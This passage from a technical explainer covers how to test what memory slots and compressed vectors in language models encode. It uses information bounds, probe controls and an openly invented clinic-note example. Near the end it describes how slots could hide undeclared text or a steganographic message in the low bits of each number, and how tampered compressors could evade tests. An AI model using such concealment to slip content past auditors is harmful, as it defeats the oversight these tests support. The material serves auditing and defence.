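Anything the decoder gets right about the source text, beyond what it could have guessed, must therefore have been in the slots. The inequality doesn't apply if the decoder has other information about the text. Under teacher forcing, the decoder also receives the correct preceding tokens, so a tester should count only the information the slots add to those tokens. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure for such cases, which counts only the information beyond what a second variable provides.

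Colaco and Lahjouji use the same inequality to show that a memory that is too small must cause errors. If the answer to a question carries $H(Y\mid Q)$ bits, there are $|\mathcal Y|$ possible answers and the memory holds at most $B$ bits, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

$$P_e\ge\frac{H(Y\mid Q)-B-1}{\log_2|\mathcal Y|}.$$

A random eight-digit code contains 26.6 bits of information, so a reader recovering it from a 10-bit memory will be wrong at least 59% of the time. But a single memory slot for Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, so this bound can't rule out that the slot stores the code, or even two thousand others like it.

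Colaco and Lahjouji also estimate that a compressor that doesn't know the question in advance needs only as many extra bits as it takes to identify the question, which seems far too low. Suppose a text settles 1,000 independent yes/no facts. A compressor that knows the question has to store 1 bit. By their estimate, one that doesn't know it would need about 11 bits, 1 for the answer and about 10 to identify the question, but to answer every question correctly it needs all 1,000. So if a tester picks a random sample of questions after compression and the reader gets nearly all of them right, that is strong evidence that the slots hold the answers to most of the questions the tester could have picked.

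### Information that a decoder can't use

A failed test proves that information is absent only if the decoder can extract everything in the vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in language models of the usual design, with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. It also reports billions of comparisons in six models, which found no two prompts with the same state. In theory, then, the last hidden state identifies the whole prompt, and a decoder that fails to recover part of the prompt from it has missed information that is there.

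Knowing this doesn't make the prompt readable. The recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose needs the hidden states at every position. At each position in turn, it tries vocabulary tokens until the resulting hidden state matches the recorded one. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work, and Badger's decoders recovered very little of long texts from that state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also starts from the states at all positions, similarly describes the problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute.

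The proof treats the numbers in a vector as exact. Models use limited precision, which leaves too few possible vectors for every very long prompt to have its own, so some must share one. For shorter prompts, a vector can still identify more than a decoder can read from it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure for this gap. They give the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages carry a great deal of mutual information about the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are worthless to anyone who can't. The paper therefore measures information relative to a set of decoders $\mathcal V$. For slots $Z$ and text $X$, the definitions are

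$$H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[z](x)\big],$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to X)=H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Z).$$

Here $f[z](x)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ gives to text $x$ when it has slots $z$, and $\varnothing$ means no slots. The inf means taking the best decoder in the set. If the set contains every possible decoder, the result is ordinary mutual information.

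Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Decrypting a message, for example, adds a lot of usable information but no mutual information. A failed test therefore shows only that the decoders in $\mathcal V$, as the tester trained them, could not extract the content. Ting and colleagues raised their reader's accuracy by 10 points through reinforcement learning without changing the slots, so only the usable information can have changed.

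A more capable decoder doesn't always give a higher figure, because it can lower both terms. A decoder that memorised the source during training can predict it without the slots, so the slots add little.

The information gain from the cramming experiments is the same subtraction for a single text, with the frozen reader as the only decoder. It is negative when the model would have done better without the input. Xu, Zhao and colleagues rule out negative averages by requiring decoders to be able to ignore their input, but a frozen reader may not be able to ignore a slot. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can be negative for single examples in any case.

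### What the decoder already knows or learns

A decoder can also give the right answer without reading anything from the vector. It may rely on prior knowledge, like the describers that inferred a person's country from the sound of the name. Or it may have learned the task from its own training examples, which is the main concern with probes.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure the second effect. Its probes predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. A probe can therefore learn the tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

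| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task. But the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a vector preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. If Nikolaou and colleagues are right, hidden states nearly always preserve the whole input.

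Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model itself to do the task. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. But it was the most selective in another of the paper's tests. The paper attributes the high random-tag score to hidden states that identify the word, which should let any capable probe learn the tags. A probe with low selectivity may still be reading a real property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also allows, but its accuracy can't establish this.

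The control task also has to match the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes all beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they used more than position.

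Belikova and colleagues' overflow probes may mostly recognise difficult questions, so a similar control would be useful for them. A tester could ask each question about several passages that contain the answer, then shuffle the overflow labels among that question's passages. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels did as well as the original, the original would have learned only about the questions.

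### Controls for memory slots

The decoder for memory slots is usually a large language model that can write much of a text without using the slots. Five comparisons help separate the decoder's contribution from the slots' contribution.

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No vectors | What the reader can predict by itself |
| Slots from another text | What any slots contribute, including subject and style that the texts share |
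| Random vectors with the same norm | Whether any unfamiliar input has the same effect |
| Random text as the source | What the slots carry when the reader can't predict the words |
| The same source with one detail changed | Whether the output depends on that detail |

Testing with slots from another text is more informative when the two texts are similar. If the slots from a cake recipe don't help the reader to reproduce a hospital note, the note's own slots might convey only that the text is a hospital note. Random text is useful for measuring capacity, but a compressor may fail on it just because its training data contained nothing similar, as probably happened with ICAE.

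Changing one detail of the text is the most precise control, since everything else stays the same. *When Less is More* used altered facts in this way and made the reader choose between the altered answer and plausible alternatives. These facts contradicted common knowledge, so a reader that relied on its training got them wrong. Training doesn't cover a private detail like an appointment, so the tester should compress both the original and the altered text and check that the output changes with the slots.

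### A check on a 200-token note

Suppose a clinic's assistant has compressed a 200-token handover note into ten memory slots for Llama-3.1-8B, or 20 tokens per slot, and the clinic still has the note. Among other things, the note records that Mr Halloran is on ward 7 and has an appointment on 14 May. The test results below are invented, except for the starting figure of 620 bits, which assumes the rate of about 3.1 bits per token that *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* reports for books.

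The tester first measures the teacher-forced cross-entropy of the note with different vectors in front of it.

| Vectors before the note | Cross-entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | |
| The note's own slots | 48 | 572 |
| Slots from another note by the same nurse | 545 | 75 |
| Slots from a recipe | 650 | −30 |
| Random vectors | 635 | −15 |

A gain of 572 bits can't be luck, because if the note were a random draw from the texts that the model expects, slots made without knowledge of it would gain $g$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-g}$. But a nurse's notes resemble each other much more than random draws would, and the other note's slots gained 75 bits from that resemblance. They would have gained more if the two notes had shared names and dates. So probably somewhat less than 500 bits of the gain are specific to this note.

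The tester can conclude that the slots carry several hundred bits about this note, and that the reader can use them to predict each word when given the correct preceding words. The total doesn't show which details the slots carry. The remaining 48 bits could be spread over the whole note, or most of them could come from a single ten-digit telephone number, which takes 33 bits.

Next, the reader writes out the note from the slots by greedy decoding. It gets 199 of the 200 tokens right but puts Mr Halloran on ward 4 instead of ward 7. With the other note's slots, it writes a different note. The reader wasn't given any of the correct text this time, so the slots are enough for it to produce nearly the whole note. The error doesn't prove that the slots lack the ward, because they raised the probability of "7" from 0.05 to 0.41, which is about 3 bits towards the correct answer. Greedy decoding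 chose "4" because the slots raised its probability slightly more, from 0.05 to 0.45.

To check the date, the tester compares the probabilities of the true date and a false one after the same preceding words $c$:

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{14 May}\mid z,c)}{P(\text{21 May}\mid z,c)}.$$

The false date is a week later, so that a weekday mentioned earlier in the note can't give the answer away.

| Slots made from | Log-likelihood ratio (bits) |
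|---|---|
| No slots | −0.1 |
| The original note | 10.9 |
| The same note with 21 May | −9.8 |
| Another note by the same nurse | 0.2 |

With the original slots, the reader assigns 14 May about 1,900 times the probability of 21 May. With slots from the altered note, it assigns 21 May the higher probability. The slots therefore carry enough information about the date to tell these two apart, and the reader uses that information.

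Telling two dates apart takes only 1 bit of information, no matter how large the ratio is. The size of the ratio reflects the reader's confidence. Singling out one date in a year takes 8.5 bits, so the tester would have to try the other dates too. That would also show whether the reader assigns some third date a higher probability than either of the two.

Finally, the tester asks 20 questions. *When Less is More* has a useful checklist for writing them, which covers the main topic, names, exact verbs, links between statements, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and what each qualifier applies to. The reader answers 19 questions correctly from the full note, 16 from the slots, 2 with neither, and 1 from the other note's slots.

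These results support using the slots for questions like the 16 that succeeded. If the 20 test questions are a random sample of the questions that matter to the clinic, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 58% to 92%. Even a perfect score would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Suppose the reader answered 19 questions correctly from the full note and 16 of those from the slots, leaving three failures to explain. For each failure, the tester can give the reader the slots and a sentence that either answer could complete, then compute the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the reader's wrong answer. In two cases, the right answer is much more probable, so the slots contain the information and the reader failed to use it when asked. In the third, the ratio is close to zero. A different decoder might still find that answer, but the clinic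 shouldn't rely on these slots for it.

### Room for undeclared content

All these tests start from a text the tester already has, so they can check only for what is in that text. The note needs about 620 bits and has ten slots. A single crammed vector in Llama-3.1-8B carried about 4,900 bits. If one slot held the whole note at that density, it would still have room for about 1,380 more tokens of ordinary English, which these tests would not check for.

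Existing crammed vectors show that this is possible. Tarasov and colleagues made vectors that each hold an average of 1,438 tokens of a book for this model. If someone declared only the first 200 tokens as the source of such a vector, a tester who scored those tokens under teacher forcing would find them all correct and miss more than a thousand others. In this simple case, letting the model keep generating past the 200th token would probably reveal the rest.

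In a less obvious case, from an appendix to the same paper, Tarasov and colleagues put a crammed vector before a passage of ordinary text in SmolLM2-1.7B and trained the vector to make the model continue the passage with a particular text. The passages were 128 to 1,024 tokens long. The vectors held 353 to 364 tokens of the continuation on average, compared with 335 when there was no passage, so adding a passage did not reduce capacity. The training doesn't require the vector to produce the hidden text without the passage, though they did not test whether it does. A tester who doesn't know the passage might therefore never see the text.

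Slots could hold content that no test using the reader would detect. Each slot has 4,096 numbers, and someone could overwrite the last bit of every number with one bit of a message. Ten slots would then carry 40,960 bits that a person could extract with a few lines of code. Changes this small would probably have little effect on the reader's output.

Correct reconstruction also doesn't rule out unwanted effects. A crammed vector can lower a model's accuracy on questions about a text even when the model has the full text. A memory slot might likewise reproduce its note correctly but interfere with the model's other tasks.

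The 4,900-bit figure is a practical ceiling for vectors optimised one text at a time, and a better search might raise it. It isn't an estimate of what compressors store, because a compressor writes its slots in one pass instead of searching for the best vector for each text. ICAE's slots carried about 34 bits each by the earlier estimate, and at that rate the note would need 18 of them. Ordinary training also gives a compressor no reason to add anything unrelated to the source. The ceiling matters when the slots come from someone who could have optimised them to hide something.

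### Trusted compressors, recompression and the original text

An operator can prevent that kind of tampering by accepting only slots from a compressor it runs itself. The operator can also test the compressor on many other texts to learn which details it usually drops. These steps leave the risk that someone tampered with the compressor's training. They also don't protect against a hostile instruction in the source text, which a good compressor would preserve.

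If the slots come from elsewhere but the source text and the compressor are available, the operator can compress the text again and compare the results. The slots should match, because a compressor normally computes the same output from the same input. By the data processing inequality, slots that depend only on the text can't carry information about something unless the text does too. Different hardware or software can change the last digits, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and a message hidden in the last bits would go undetected. It is safer to discard the received slots and use the new ones.

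Recompression might help even after someone has deleted the source. The operator could have the reader write out a copy, compress that copy and compare the result with the stored slots. If the uniqueness that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for hidden states also holds for the compressor, only the true text would match. In the invented example, the copy with ward 4 should not match, and the operator could try other ward numbers until one did. This idea is untested, and rounding could make very similar texts hard to tell apart. It would also weaken privacy, because anyone with the slots and the compressor could test guesses about the deleted text.

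Keeping the original text is simpler and takes little storage. At about four bytes per token, the note takes up about 800 bytes, while its ten slots take up 81,920. The clinic can then read the note, correct it, compress it again with a better compressor, or give the reader the text whenever a mistake would be serious. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that, for the same budget, a memory that can retrieve what it discarded outperforms one that can't, with the largest gains on questions about the discarded material. They also predict that errors will grow faster and faster when an agent repeatedly summarises its memory without keeping the original, but stay level when it can return to the original. The text shows only what went into the slots, though, so the operator still has to test how the slots affect the reader.

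Soft prompts have no source text to keep or compress again. The closest equivalent is to repeat the training with the same data, starting values and order of examples, then use the new prompt in place of the old one. An auditor who receives only the finished vectors can only test how the model behaves with them.
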